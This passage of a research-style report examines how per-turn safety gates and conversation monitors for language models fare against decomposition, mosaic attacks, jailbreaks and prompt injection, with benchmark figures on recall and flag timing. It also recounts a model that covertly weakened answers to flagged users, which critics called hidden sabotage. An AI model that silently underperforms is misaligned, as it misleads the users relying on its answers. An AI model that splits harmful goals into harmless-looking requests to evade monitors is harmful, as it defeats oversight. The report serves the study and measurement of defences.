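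A randomised rule could accept every applicant with a 2 and half of those with a 1. An unqualified applicant who changed to a 2 would raise their chance of acceptance from 0.5 to 1, but that gain only equals the cost of changing, so nobody changes. The rule is right about all the qualified applicants and half of the unqualified ones, or 75% overall.

Braverman and Garg also consider *efficiency*, which is accuracy minus what qualified applicants spend on changing their features. For a broad class of costs, they prove that a designer can always reach the highest efficiency with a rule that gives nobody a reason to change their features. In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, Geary and Gouk (2025) report that the best randomised rule is always at least as accurate as the best fixed rule, and sometimes more accurate. This differs from the all-or-nothing advice on randomising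 in the previous section, which came from other theoretical work.

The scheme works only if the designer sticks to it. Once nobody changes their features, the designer can see who is qualified and would make fewer mistakes by dropping the randomness. Braverman and Garg prove that any randomised rule that beats the best fixed rule gives the designer this incentive. They suggest adding noise to the features instead, because it is easier to restrict what a decision-maker sees than to make it ignore what it has seen.

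Each applicant in the example gets one decision, but a chat user can send the same request again. A request with a 50% chance of passing each time has about a 97% chance of passing at least once in five attempts, unless the gate reuses its first decision. And when a single answer could do great harm, an operator can hardly let half of the dangerous requests through to discourage rewording.

### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

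When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it disclosed that requests about building frontier language models were a flagged category, but users would see no notice when one of their requests was flagged. Users did see a notice when a flag for cybersecurity or biology switched them to another model. According to the system card, Anthropic's technical description of the model, quoted in *Behold Mythos!*, the company could weaken answers about building frontier models by modifying the prompt, by using steering vectors (adjustments to the network's internal activity), or by parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which retrains only a small share of the weights.

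Anthropic said it restricted such requests because Claude might speed up other developers who were building equally risky systems without comparable safeguards, according to a statement quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. It acknowledged uncertainty about the severity of this risk. A longer passage quoted in Willison's (2026) *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* adds that using safeguards to enforce the existing ban on building competing models would avoid helping those most willing to break it.

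Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that AI researchers and developers accused Anthropic of "secret sabotage". Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes the objections. Critics feared that academics would not be able to benchmark the model or use it for AI research in the public interest. A researcher who got a poor answer couldn't know whether the model lacked the ability or Anthropic had held it back. Others said that silent changes made it hard to trust any Anthropic release. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that a model that becomes less intelligent without telling its user is itself misaligned.

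Late on 10 June, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible and send flagged requests to Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the statement in which the company explained its original choice. "Visible safeguards can be probed," Anthropic wrote, so they have to be robust, which takes time. It could aim hidden safeguards more narrowly, which allowed it to release the model quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic called this the wrong tradeoff, apologised, and said users should know which safeguards are in place and why. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the category entirely.

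Anthropic's explanation fits the theory. In the invented example, a hidden gate can stay at 0.70 as long as users don't learn its rule, while a visible one has to move to 0.55 and block more harmless requests. Hiding the flag also removes the yes-or-no answer that a search depends on. A determined developer could still compare Fable's answers with another model's, but a drop in quality is much harder to interpret than a notice.

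The critics also have a good point about mistakes. The Understanding AI article reports that the service switched to a weaker model when its writer asked Fable "What is protein?" the day after the launch. The same question later got a normal answer. With a hidden safeguard, the writer would have received a poor answer and no clear sign that a filter was responsible. People who don't know that a gate has flagged them can't reword the request, choose another model or complain, so outsiders had no good way to check Anthropic's claim of very few false positives. The company's statement gave no figures for that claim or for how much harder the hidden version was to probe.

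### The order that suspended Fable 5

A separate dispute, over cybersecurity, began on 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an export control order that barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. To comply, the company switched off both models for every customer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter.

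Anthropic wrote that the letter cited national security but gave no details of the concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way of getting past the model's safeguards, but Anthropic had received only verbal evidence of it. According to the company, the technique was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. Anthropic found that other public models could also discover them without a bypass.

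Anthropic distinguished this narrow jailbreak from a universal one, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. It said that its own teams and outside testers, including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, though it expected that someone eventually would. It said it aimed to keep jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to develop, and to detect successful ones through monitoring. Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially stop all new releases if the whole industry did the same. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

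This is the company's account, and it doesn't link the order to the change to visible fallback two days earlier. That change applied to requests about building AI models, whereas cybersecurity flags had been visible from the start. Anthropic also doesn't explain how anyone found the technique, so the episode is no evidence that visible flags helped anyone find it. The technique as described relies on the overlap between repairing and exploiting software flaws, which any programmer would know about. When Anthropic later redeployed Fable 5, it used the stricter cybersecurity classifier described earlier.

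## Why can a check on each turn miss a harmful conversation?

The searches described so far look for a version of a single request that will pass. In a conversation, a user can instead keep every request mild and collect answers that are harmful only when combined. A per-turn check may judge each request correctly and still miss the harm, because no single request contains it.

### Requests that are harmful only together

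*Decomposition* means splitting a harmful goal into requests that each look harmless. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define it formally. A user with a harmful goal h sends the requests q₁ to qₖ, and two conditions hold:

q₁ ∪ q₂ ∪ … ∪ qₖ ⊨ h

qᵢ ⊭ h for every i from 1 to k

Here ∪ combines the requests and ⊨ means "is enough to accomplish". The requests achieve the goal together, but none does alone. A monitor that reads only the newest message would assign h a probability near 0, while an ideal monitor that has read the whole conversation would assign it a probability near 1.

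The conditions still hold if the user mixes in unrelated harmless requests. They also don't guarantee that every request looks innocent, since a request to log in with someone else's password may fall well short of the final goal and still look suspicious.

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes decomposition from conversations that escalate until the model writes something forbidden. The last reply in an escalating conversation is harmful by itself, so a gate that reads only that reply can block it. A decomposed conversation may contain no reply that is harmful by itself.

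### Six turns at 0.2

Suppose a gate blocks any turn that scores 0.7 or more, and a user sends six requests that score 0.2 each. The gate checks each score separately, so it blocks nothing. Sixty such turns would pass too, because the highest score would still be 0.2.

Adding up the scores would give 1.2, which is over the threshold, but six unrelated questions that score 0.2 each would give the same total. No formula can distinguish the two conversations using only these scores, so a monitor has to read the six texts together.

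The operator could lower the threshold to 0.2, which would catch all six turns. The gate would then also flag every harmless turn that scores 0.2 or more, and a long conversation contains many turns that it could flag by mistake. If the gate wrongly flags a share p of harmless turns, and its mistakes are independent, the share of harmless n-turn conversations with at least one flag is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

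With a false-positive rate of 1% per turn, this comes to 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18% of 20-turn conversations.

| False positives per turn | 5-turn conversations flagged | 20-turn conversations flagged | 50-turn conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 5% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 39% |
| 4% | 18% | 56% | 87% |

The last row uses the rate from the invented service at the start of this report. To flag only 1% of harmless 20-turn conversations, a gate would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless turn in 2,000.

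Real mistakes are not independent, because people such as virologists use risky-looking words turn after turn. If the mistakes always fall on the same people, the share of flagged conversations could be as low as 1%, but those people would get a flag on every turn.

A user can also respond to a lower threshold by splitting the goal further, for instance into twelve requests that score 0.1 each. The user can keep doing this as long as each answer still contains something useful.

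### When the evidence lies in the combination

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, describe such splitting as a mosaic. They write a forbidden text w as

w = S({e₁, e₂, …, eₙ})

where the e's are permitted pieces and S is the structure that joins them. One of their examples is ransomware, whose individual functions can all have ordinary uses. A filter that checks one text at a time can guarantee only that each piece is permitted. They note that Isaac Asimov described a similar loophole in his laws of robotics, in which several robots each do something that seems innocent and together poison a human.

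The pieces can be as small as single letters, and a gate can't forbid letters without making the model useless. Glukhov and colleagues consider a worst case in which the model has only two permitted replies. It could still reveal a forbidden text one bit at a time, if it followed the user's instructions perfectly and no gate blocked those instructions.

Glukhov and colleagues also explain why this worst case may matter little in practice, because the user has to know the structure S. Someone who assembles a text from single letters must already know the text, so they learn nothing new from the model. The danger comes from pieces that are large enough to contain knowledge the user lacks but small enough to look harmless. The researchers say this risk needs to be assessed case by case.

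They call defence against mosaics futile in most cases, because the user can request each piece in a separate conversation, where the filter can't see the others. A monitor that reads a whole conversation can catch harm split across its turns, but not harm split across several conversations, accounts or models.

Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues tested monitoring across a series of requests in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025). According to Pramod and colleagues, the study's dataset, DecomposedHarm, splits harmful tasks for AI agents, which can act through tools such as email, into subtasks that seem harmless, and people then checked the resulting sequences. The agent section has 582 harmful and 583 harmless sequences. The harmful ones contain three to thirteen requests, with a median of seven, and a label marks the request at which the goal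 becomes achievable.

Chen and colleagues' *sequential monitor* is a language model that rereads the user's requests each time a new one arrives and judges whether together they are harmful. With 2025 models, these monitors did better than monitors that judged each request separately, and they still performed well even with cheap models. Inserting random harmless subtasks made the harmful sequences harder to recognise.

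In October 2026, Pramod and colleagues repeated the comparison with newer models. They had Gemma 4, an open model from Google, write the assistant's replies and simulate the tools. They then measured each monitor's *recall*, the share of harmful conversations it flags, at a threshold that flagged at most 10% of harmless conversations. AUC is the probability that a monitor scores a random harmful conversation above a random harmless one. These are the results with Gemma 4 as the monitor:

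| What the monitor reads | What it judges | AUC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's latest message | Assistant's latest action | 0.904 | 78% |
| Conversation so far | Assistant's latest action | 0.952 | 94% |
| Conversation so far | Intent behind all the tasks together | 0.960 | 96% |
| User's requests and tool results so far | Chance of a harmful goal | 0.945 | 94% |

The last row uses one of Chen and colleagues' prompts. The first two rows give the cleanest comparison, because both monitors judge the same thing and only the second has the earlier messages. Adding those messages raised recall by 16 percentage points.

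All nine models tested with both monitors had higher recall when judging the whole conversation's intent than when judging a single message, but the size of the gain varied. Without inserted harmless requests, recall rose from 35% to 95% for Mistral Small 3.2, but only from 90% to 97% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Inserting harmless requests lowered Gemma's recall by at most five points with any monitor, so newer models seem fairly robust to this kind of padding.

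A per-turn check can still catch 78% of harmful conversations, because many contain steps that look bad by themselves and the assistant often does something plainly harmful several requests before the final goal. A more careful attacker would leave fewer such steps. Pramod and colleagues caution that their fixed set of conversations doesn't show how well a monitor would resist someone deliberately trying to evade it. Their recall figures also leave out 105 of the 1,164 harmful conversations, because the assistant did nothing concretely harmful in them.

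### Can a filter ever be certain about content?

In their 2023 paper, Glukhov and colleagues also argue that no filter can reliably judge the meaning of even a single text. Part of their argument concerns computer programs. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, such as acting as malware, unless all programs have the property or none do. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real machines, because it assumes unlimited memory, but they point to the long struggle to detect viruses as evidence that the problem is hard in practice too.

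The other part concerns encoded text and makes two assumptions. The model can apply any reversible transformation that the user describes, such as a cipher, and a forbidden text remains forbidden in encoded form if the user can decode it. Suppose the model outputs a bread recipe. Some transformation would turn a forbidden text into exactly that recipe, and the filter can't determine whether the user can reverse it. A filter that must never let a forbidden text through therefore has to block the recipe and, by the same reasoning, every other output. Under these assumptions, such a filter can permit either every output or none.

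This rules out a guarantee, but not a low error rate. The proof only requires that a hidden message be possible, whereas a real gate can estimate how likely one is. A cipher that turns malware into a fluent bread recipe would be very contrived, and users don't usually know in advance which outputs will pass. The encoding instructions also have to reach the model, and a gate that reads the user's messages may detect them. Glukhov and colleagues say their impossibility proof for outputs doesn't cover filters that consider inputs and outputs together, although they expect mosaics to work against those too. They recommend treating misuse as a security problem and adding measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

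### What the replies give away

Whether six questions add up to something dangerous also depends on the answers. A question about a software flaw might get a general explanation from one model and working code from another. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, therefore judge the conversation together with the reply that the model is about to send. They define a test

Suff(xₜ, g) ∈ {0, 1}

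where xₜ contains all earlier messages and replies, the newest message and the pending reply. The result is 1 if this information would be enough for a capable person to achieve the harmful goal g. The first turn with a result of 1 is the *closure turn*. Two users can send identical messages and reach closure at different turns, or one may never reach it, because their models answered differently.

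A monitor that reads only the user's messages has to predict what the model will reveal. A strict monitor blocks conversations in which the model would have given only general information, while a lenient one lets through the reply that completes the harm. Giving the monitor more of the conversation history doesn't solve this unless the history includes the model's replies.

Pramod and colleagues copied harmful conversations up to the point where the assistant first did something harmful, and replaced that step with a refusal. With one of Chen and colleagues' prompts, Gemma flagged about 86% of these copies and another model, Qwen3.6, flagged 87%. The prompt doesn't show the monitor any replies, so neither model could detect the refusal.

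Letting the monitor read the replies didn't fix this automatically. The monitor that judged the intent behind the whole conversation flagged 82% to 99% of the copies on nine models, and most of those models rated the refusal as highly suspicious. These flags may well be correct if the operator wants to find users with harmful aims, but they are mistakes if the purpose is to stop harmful replies, since the copies no longer contained any.

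Shen and colleagues also reran the sequential monitor, on conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity. Their harmless conversations share technical vocabulary with the harmful ones, and their simulated attacker chose each question in light of the previous answers. The monitor did much worse than on DecomposedHarm:

| Model running the sequential monitor | Harmless conversations blocked | Harmful conversations not blocked by the closure turn |
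|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 35% | 41% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 30% | 47% |
| Qwen3-4B | 10% | 83% |

Shen and colleagues attribute this tradeoff to the missing replies. When they gave GPT-5.2 the full conversation and the pending reply, it blocked only 17% of harmless conversations but failed to block 79% of the harmful ones in time. They also changed the prompt and didn't compare the two setups at the same false-positive rate, so their results don't show how much the replies helped. The results do show that a general model doesn't necessarily make good use of the replies.

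### Measuring the leak

If a conversation contains no single forbidden reply, counting forbidden replies can't measure its harm. In their 2024 paper, Glukhov and colleagues instead measure how much closer the answers bring someone to a forbidden conclusion. If p₀ is the person's confidence in the correct answer before the conversation and p₁ is their confidence afterwards, the leakage is

p₁ log(p₁ ÷ p₀)

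The logarithm measures the relative gain in confidence, and multiplying by p₁ gives little weight to gains that leave the person unsure. Confidence increases ninefold when it rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and when it rises from 0.001 to 0.009, but with natural logarithms the first rise gives a leakage of 1.98 and the second only 0.02.

Glukhov and colleagues selected biology and chemistry questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, that Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged as unsafe. A small language model had to answer them with help from a larger one, while Llama Guard checked every message between them. In one condition, the small model asked about parts of the problem and combined the answers. In the other, it used PAIR, an established automated method for getting a model to answer a forbidden question directly.

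| Small model and method | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry | Flags per attempt, biology | Flags per attempt, chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, decomposition | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Mistral 7B, PAIR | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.15 | 2.07 |
| Llama 8B, decomposition | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Llama 8B, PAIR | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.58 |

A typical attempt took six exchanges. When Llama asked about biology, the classifier raised about one flag per 33 attempts, so an operator who watched only for flags would have noticed very little. Decomposition leaked more than PAIR in all four comparisons, although the difference for Mistral on chemistry could easily be due to chance (p = 0.32).

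If the logarithms are natural, a leakage of 0.95 could mean that confidence rose from 0.25, a blind guess among four options, to about 0.81. But picking the right option on a test is much easier than making a weapon. Glukhov and colleagues compared the small model's answers with what it could do alone, not with a search engine, so some of the leaked information may be easy to find elsewhere. The models and the classifier date from 2024, and newer ones may give different figures.

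The paper also bounds the total leakage. If a gate limits the expected leakage of each exchange to ε, the total over k exchanges is at most kε, plus a term for answers that reveal more in combination than separately. Under some assumptions that term is zero. A limit of 0.05 per exchange then allows a total of up to 1 over 20 exchanges, about as much as Mistral obtained on biology. To keep that total to 0.1, the limit per exchange would have to be 0.005.

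Glukhov and colleagues describe a gate that could enforce such a limit by sending the model's reply only some of the time and an empty reply otherwise. The probability of sending the real reply is

t = min(ε ÷ largest expected leakage from one exchange, 1)

If the worst exchange could leak 1 and the limit is 0.005, users get a real reply to one request in 200. Wherever the gate applies this rule, honest users get real replies no more often than attackers do.

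Nobody could run this gate on a real chatbot, because setting t requires knowing the worst leakage over every possible question and everything an attacker might already believe. The bound is useful mainly for showing that the limit on each reply must get stricter as the number of turns grows. The bound assumes that the gate ignores earlier exchanges, since users can start new conversations. A monitor with the full history could in principle let early answers through freely and intervene only as the total leakage approached the overall limit.

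### The same conversation from different people

A security teacher and a thief get the same score for the same words, and they can also hold the same conversation from start to finish. Shen and colleagues introduce their problem with a sequence of innocent-looking turns that could come from an honest user or an attacker. When two people's conversations are identical, a monitor that reads nothing else can't treat them differently except by chance.

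Suppose one user in 10,000 has a harmful aim, and such users are 20 times as likely as others to hold a particular conversation. By Bayes' rule, about one in 500 people who hold that conversation is malicious, so blocking it turns away about 499 honest people for each attacker. If both groups are equally likely to hold it, the conversation provides no evidence of a user's aim, and the malicious share stays at one in 10,000. Reading more turns helps only if honest and malicious users start to behave differently, and a patient attacker can try to keep behaving like an honest user.

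The operator can still choose to withhold certain information from everyone, whatever their reasons for wanting it. The sufficiency test partly works this way, since it is based on what a capable person could do with the replies. Yet Shen and colleagues label every conversation from a harmless goal as having no closure turn. If a harmless conversation in their dataset matched a harmful one word for word, any monitor that gave both the same decision would get one wrong.

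Glukhov and colleagues prove a related limit on how much a gate can let honest users learn. If the gate restricts leakage to ε, an honest user can learn at most ε plus an allowance from an exchange. The allowance is large when the user's question has little to do with the forbidden one, or when the replies make an attacker more confident in permissible conclusions. Someone asking about bread therefore needn't lose anything, but a vaccine researcher whose question nearly coincides with a forbidden one may learn little more than an attacker would. This is in effect what happens when Anthropic sends virology questions to a weaker model no matter who asks. To treat the researcher better, the operator needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as a verified employer or the account's earlier behaviour.

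## How should a multi-turn safety test be built and scored?

Some multi-turn tests measure the model that answers, usually by the share of its replies that a judge finds unsafe. Others measure a monitor, by how many harmful and how many harmless conversations it flags. In both kinds, the result depends heavily on who writes the user's messages, how many attempts the tester allows, which harmless conversations the test includes, and what counts as success.

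### Fixed scripts or an adaptive attacker

A fixed script sends the same messages whatever the model replies. It takes few resources to run and gives every model the same prompts, but it can't respond to a refusal or follow up on a partial answer. An adaptive attacker, usually another language model, reads each reply before writing the next message.

Sheoran and Hao (2026), in *MultiTurnPSB*, compared the two on medical questions. They took 466 prompts from PatientSafetyBench, which covers risks such as harmful advice and misdiagnosis, and extended each to four turns. In the scripted version, GPT-4o-mini wrote the follow-ups in advance, applying three kinds of pressure in a set order. In a second version, a model kept that order but reworded each follow-up after seeing the last reply. In the live version, the attacker read the whole conversation and chose its own tactics. GPT-4o-mini also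 judged the replies on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 or more counted as unsafe. These are the shares of unsafe replies at each turn:

| Model tested | Attack | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Fixed script | 34.5% | 50.9% | 60.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Reworded script | 34.3% | 54.9% | 54.5% | 59.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Live, by GPT-4o-mini | 34.8% | 77.7% | 77.5% | 78.8% |
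| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Live, by GPT-4o-mini | 31.8% | 28.3% | 10.5% | 4.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Live, by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32.8% | 49.4% | 27.7% | 33.7% |

Rewording the script made little difference by turn 4, but letting the attacker choose its tactics raised the rate at which GPT-4.1-mini complied by another 19 percentage points. A tester who used only scripts would have greatly underestimated that rate.

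A single-turn test would also have missed the difference between the two models. Against the same attacker, GPT-4.1-mini's rate rose from 34.8% to 78.8%, while Claude's fell from 31.8% to 4.1%. The initial gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43). Claude pointed out the manipulation in 0.9% of its first replies and 38.8% of its fourth. Sheoran and Hao hypothesize that GPT-4.1-mini treats a long conversation as a sign that the user is legitimate, while Claude treats persistence as suspicious, but they couldn't inspect how either company trained its model.

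Sheoran and Hao acknowledge a flaw in the last row of the table. When Claude played the attacker, it refused to write the next message in 7.9% of conversations at turn 2, 32.2% at turn 3 and 53.9% at turn 4. The test software didn't detect these refusals and passed them to the tested model as user messages. A refusal is easy to answer safely, so the figures for turns 3 and 4 make Claude look safer than it was. The comparison between GPT-4.1-mini and Claude isn't affected, because GPT-4o-mini played the attacker there and never refused in 1,398 turns.

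At turn 2 of that row, Claude gave unsafe replies 49.4% of the time when the attacker was also Claude and 28.3% of the time when it was GPT-4o-mini. About half of GPT-4o-mini's messages at that turn only restated the request. Claude's 4.1% therefore partly reflects a weak attacker, and a stronger one might have produced a much higher figure. Both tested models date from 2025 and ran without the instructions that a real medical service would add, so the numbers don't describe products in use now.

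### Scoring a whole conversation

Claude's 4.1% covers only turn 4, but a user who gets what they want at turn 1 doesn't need to go that far. Claude gave an unsafe reply at turn 1 in 31.8% of the conversations, so at least that share contained an unsafe reply.

*SaFeR-Steer* (2026) uses several scores for whole dialogues, including the share with any unsafe reply, the average of each dialogue's worst safety score, the failure rate on the final turn, and the share that reach turn 8 without an unsafe reply. The share with any unsafe reply is the most relevant when one dangerous answer is enough to do harm. The final-turn failure rate shows whether a model recovers after giving in, which matters more for a chatbot that might slowly start to encourage a distressed user.

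MultiTurnPSB couldn't have detected decomposition with any of these scores, because its judge saw only the current message and the reply to it.

The length of the test also matters. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a test of AI companions, generates each of its 1,300 dialogues separately at one, three, five and seven turns, and the judge marks which replies were unsafe. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested much longer conversations. Each of three open models faced a persistent simulated user, played by a second copy of the same model. Depending on the model and the prompt, 85% to 100% of first replies were safe. The share fell to between 38% and 61% by the sixth reply, and to between 15% and 44% by the fifty-first.

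The tests used only two starting prompts and one classifier, Llama Guard, to judge every reply. The conversations also continued after the first unsafe reply. That reply stays in the conversation history and may encourage more unsafe replies, so the figures for later turns don't show how long a model goes before its first one.

### How many attempts

An attacker who fails can try again, so the chance of at least one success grows with each attempt, just as the chance of a false positive grows with each turn. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) illustrates this with independent attempts that each have a 1% chance of success. After 90 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 60%. The model is as safe on the last attempt as on the first, so a published *attack success rate*, the share of harmful goals that an attacker achieves, means little without the number of attempts.

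The judge's errors accumulate in the same way. Suppose a judge mislabels 1% of safe replies as unsafe, independently each time, and the test counts a goal as achieved if any of 90 replies gets that label. A model that gives only safe replies would then fail on about 60% of the goals. For this reason, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends checking the whole procedure, including the step that selects among many replies.

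Real attempts are seldom independent. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, ran each attack four times. On average, a single run compromised the agents on 46.0% of tasks. The average share of tasks with at least one compromise rose to 51.0% after two runs, 53.4% after three and 55.0% after four. If the runs had been independent, it would have reached about 91% after four. The figures suggest that most tasks led to a compromise either nearly every time or hardly ever, so repeating them added little.

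Therefore, no formula can convert a success rate for one attempt into a rate for a hundred. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends choosing the numbers of attempts before the test and reporting the success rate at each, so that testers can't pick a flattering number afterwards. When *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gave several multi-turn attack methods the same limits and judge, their ranking changed substantially. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many claims about which system is safer rest on "apples-to-oranges comparisons" of this sort.

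A tester also needs enough samples to see rare failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that estimates of a prompt's failure rate changed little after about 20 to 50 samples. That is enough for common failures. But if a prompt fails 1% of the time, a 20-sample test has about an 82% chance of seeing no failures, and an attacker with 90 attempts would probably succeed at least once.

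### Harmless conversations that look harmful

A monitor that flagged everything would catch every attack, so a test also needs harmless conversations. If these are all about recipes and holidays, a monitor can score well by reacting only to alarming words. The test should therefore include *hard negatives*, which are harmless conversations made to resemble harmful ones in topic and vocabulary.

Sheoran and Hao tested two language models as classifiers on 464 of their harmful medical prompts and 100 prompts from XSTest, a set of safe questions that look unsafe. Claude Sonnet missed 0.86% of the harmful prompts and flagged 16% of the safe ones. GPT-4.1-mini missed 5.4% and flagged 45%. GPT-4.1-mini would probably flag a smaller share of patients' safe questions than the nearly half that Sheoran and Hao predict, because most patients' questions don't resemble unsafe ones as closely as XSTest's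 do. With only 100 safe prompts, Claude's true rate of flagging such questions could be anywhere from about 10% to 24%. Because each safe example was a single message, the test doesn't measure how often either classifier would flag a long harmless conversation.

The same experiment illustrates why accuracy can be the wrong score for a gate. The classifier chose among five kinds of medical risk and a harmless category. As the live attack went on, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell from 95.5% at turn 1 to 48.5% at turn 4. Nearly all its errors confused one kind of risk with another, and at turn 4 it mistook only 1.5% of the messages for harmless. Each flag added a warning to the message before the tested model read it. The warnings cut unsafe replies at turn 4 from 78.8% to 26.6%, even though they often named the wrong risk.

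Hard negatives also separate monitors that otherwise look equally good. The misuse-monitoring benchmark that Pramod and colleagues built at Oxford covers *prompt injection* as well as decomposition. In a prompt injection, someone hides a malicious instruction in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. The benchmark has about 6,200 transcripts:

| Set | Transcripts | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
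| Decomposition | 1,165 | 582 |
| Decomposition with harmless requests inserted | 582 | 582 |
| Copies of harmful decompositions that end in a refusal | 1,644 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 2,828 | 1,881 |

Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations on it. Fourteen were prompts for general language models, and the other three used ready-made safety classifiers, one of them with two different lists of forbidden content.

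The harmless decomposition transcripts are ordinary tasks with several steps. With these, a monitor that read the whole conversation did about equally well whether it judged the overall intent or only the assistant's latest action. The harmless injection transcripts are much harder to tell from the harmful ones, because both contain the same kind of malicious instruction and differ only in whether the agent ignores it. With these, the monitor that judged overall intent had an AUC of only 0.521, barely better than chance, while the one that judged the latest action reached 0.985.

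The copies that end in a refusal are even harder for monitors. Monitors that judged actions were set to flag at most 10% of ordinary harmless conversations, but on most models they flagged 28% to 48% of these copies, even when the assistant refused at the first harmful step. Those flags came from earlier messages, before the assistant had done anything the benchmark counts as harmful.

### Marking when harm begins

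Flagging an agent after it has sent out stolen data doesn't recover the data, so Pramod and colleagues label a *harm window* in each harmful transcript. The window opens at the first message in which the agent commits to a concretely harmful action and closes when the agent takes the action that accomplishes the overall goal.

In the worked example, a transcript of 72 messages numbered from 0, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14 but doesn't send it. At message 25 it commits to sending the email, which opens the window for a timely flag. At message 67 it commits to forwarding stolen financial data, and at message 68 it forwards the data, which closes the window. A first flag is early at message 14, timely at 25 or 67, and late at 71, and only a timely flag earns credit. The median window is ten messages long in decomposition transcripts but only two in injection transcripts, because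 an agent usually obeys an injected instruction at once.

The closure turn described earlier depends instead on what the replies have told the user, whether or not an agent has done anything harmful.

Claude Opus 5 chose where each decomposition window opens, without seeing the attacker's goal or the original dataset's label. When a second copy of Claude relabelled 40 of the transcripts, it chose the same message in 37. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the same message in only 27, and the disagreements were mainly about whether an action was harmful. No person labelled the transcripts, so a monitor could lose credit for a flag that a human reader would have considered timely.

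### A high AUC with poor timing

AUC measures how well a monitor ranks harmful conversations above harmless ones. Here it depends only on the highest score in each conversation, so it doesn't measure when the monitor raises a flag. Suppose a monitor gives the messages of a harmful conversation the scores 3, 8, 8 and 10, and the harm begins at the fourth message. If no harmless conversation scores above 6, the AUC is a perfect 1 whatever the threshold. But a threshold of 7 would flag the conversation at the second message, which is early, and a threshold of 9 would flag it at the fourth, which is timely.

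Recall has the same blind spot, since it counts a flag anywhere in a harmful conversation. Pramod and colleagues split it into three parts:

recall = early + timely + late

They set each threshold on a separate group of harmless conversations, aiming to flag 10% of them, and then applied it to the rest. With Gemma 4 as the monitor, the first flags on harmful decompositions fell as follows:

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Early | Timely | Late | Never flagged |
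|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's latest message | Latest action | 44% | 33% | 1% | 22% |
| Conversation so far | Latest action | 74% | 21% | 1% | 4% |
| Conversation so far | Overall intent | 89% | 4% | 1% | 6% |
| Quotes that a first model call picks from the conversation | Overall suspicion | 52% | 38% | 2% | 8% |

The second monitor has an AUC of 0.95 and flags 96% of the harmful conversations, but only 21% of them within the window. Nearly all its other flags come too early.

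An early flag can be justified. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of them. Eighteen were on preparation, such as drafting a phishing message, which the labelling rules deliberately exclude. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the label was late, and only one had no harmful content behind it. The monitor that judged overall intent also scored the user's requests, so it often flagged the request just before the agent's harmful step. When the researchers counted only its scores for the assistant's messages, its timely share rose from 4% to 16%.

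For an operator who mainly wants to prevent harm, an early flag on a real attack is a success. But monitors that flag early can also interrupt harmless users who do the same preparation, such as a security team that drafts a fake phishing email to train its staff. The benchmark's ordinary harmless tasks aren't designed to represent these users, so its false-positive rate may understate how often such monitors would interrupt them.

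The choice of threshold can change which monitor looks best. When Pramod and colleagues picked the threshold in hindsight, to give as many timely flags as possible without exceeding the 10% limit, the second monitor's timely share rose from 21% to 43%, overtaking the first monitor, which stayed at 33%. In practice, an operator has to set the threshold before the attacks arrive, and the limit may still not hold on new conversations. The second monitor's threshold flagged 13% of the remaining harmless conversations.

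### A fixed false-positive budget

Any monitor can raise its recall by flagging more conversations, so a fair comparison allows each one the same false positive rate. Pramod and colleagues chose 10% because it was the strictest common limit that most of their monitors could meet. They tested three of their main monitors, running on Gemma 4, on both decomposition and injection. In five of these six tests, no threshold could meet a 2% limit because too many harmless conversations had received the highest possible score. If 5% of harmless conversations score 10 out of 10, even the strictest threshold has a 5% false positive rate.

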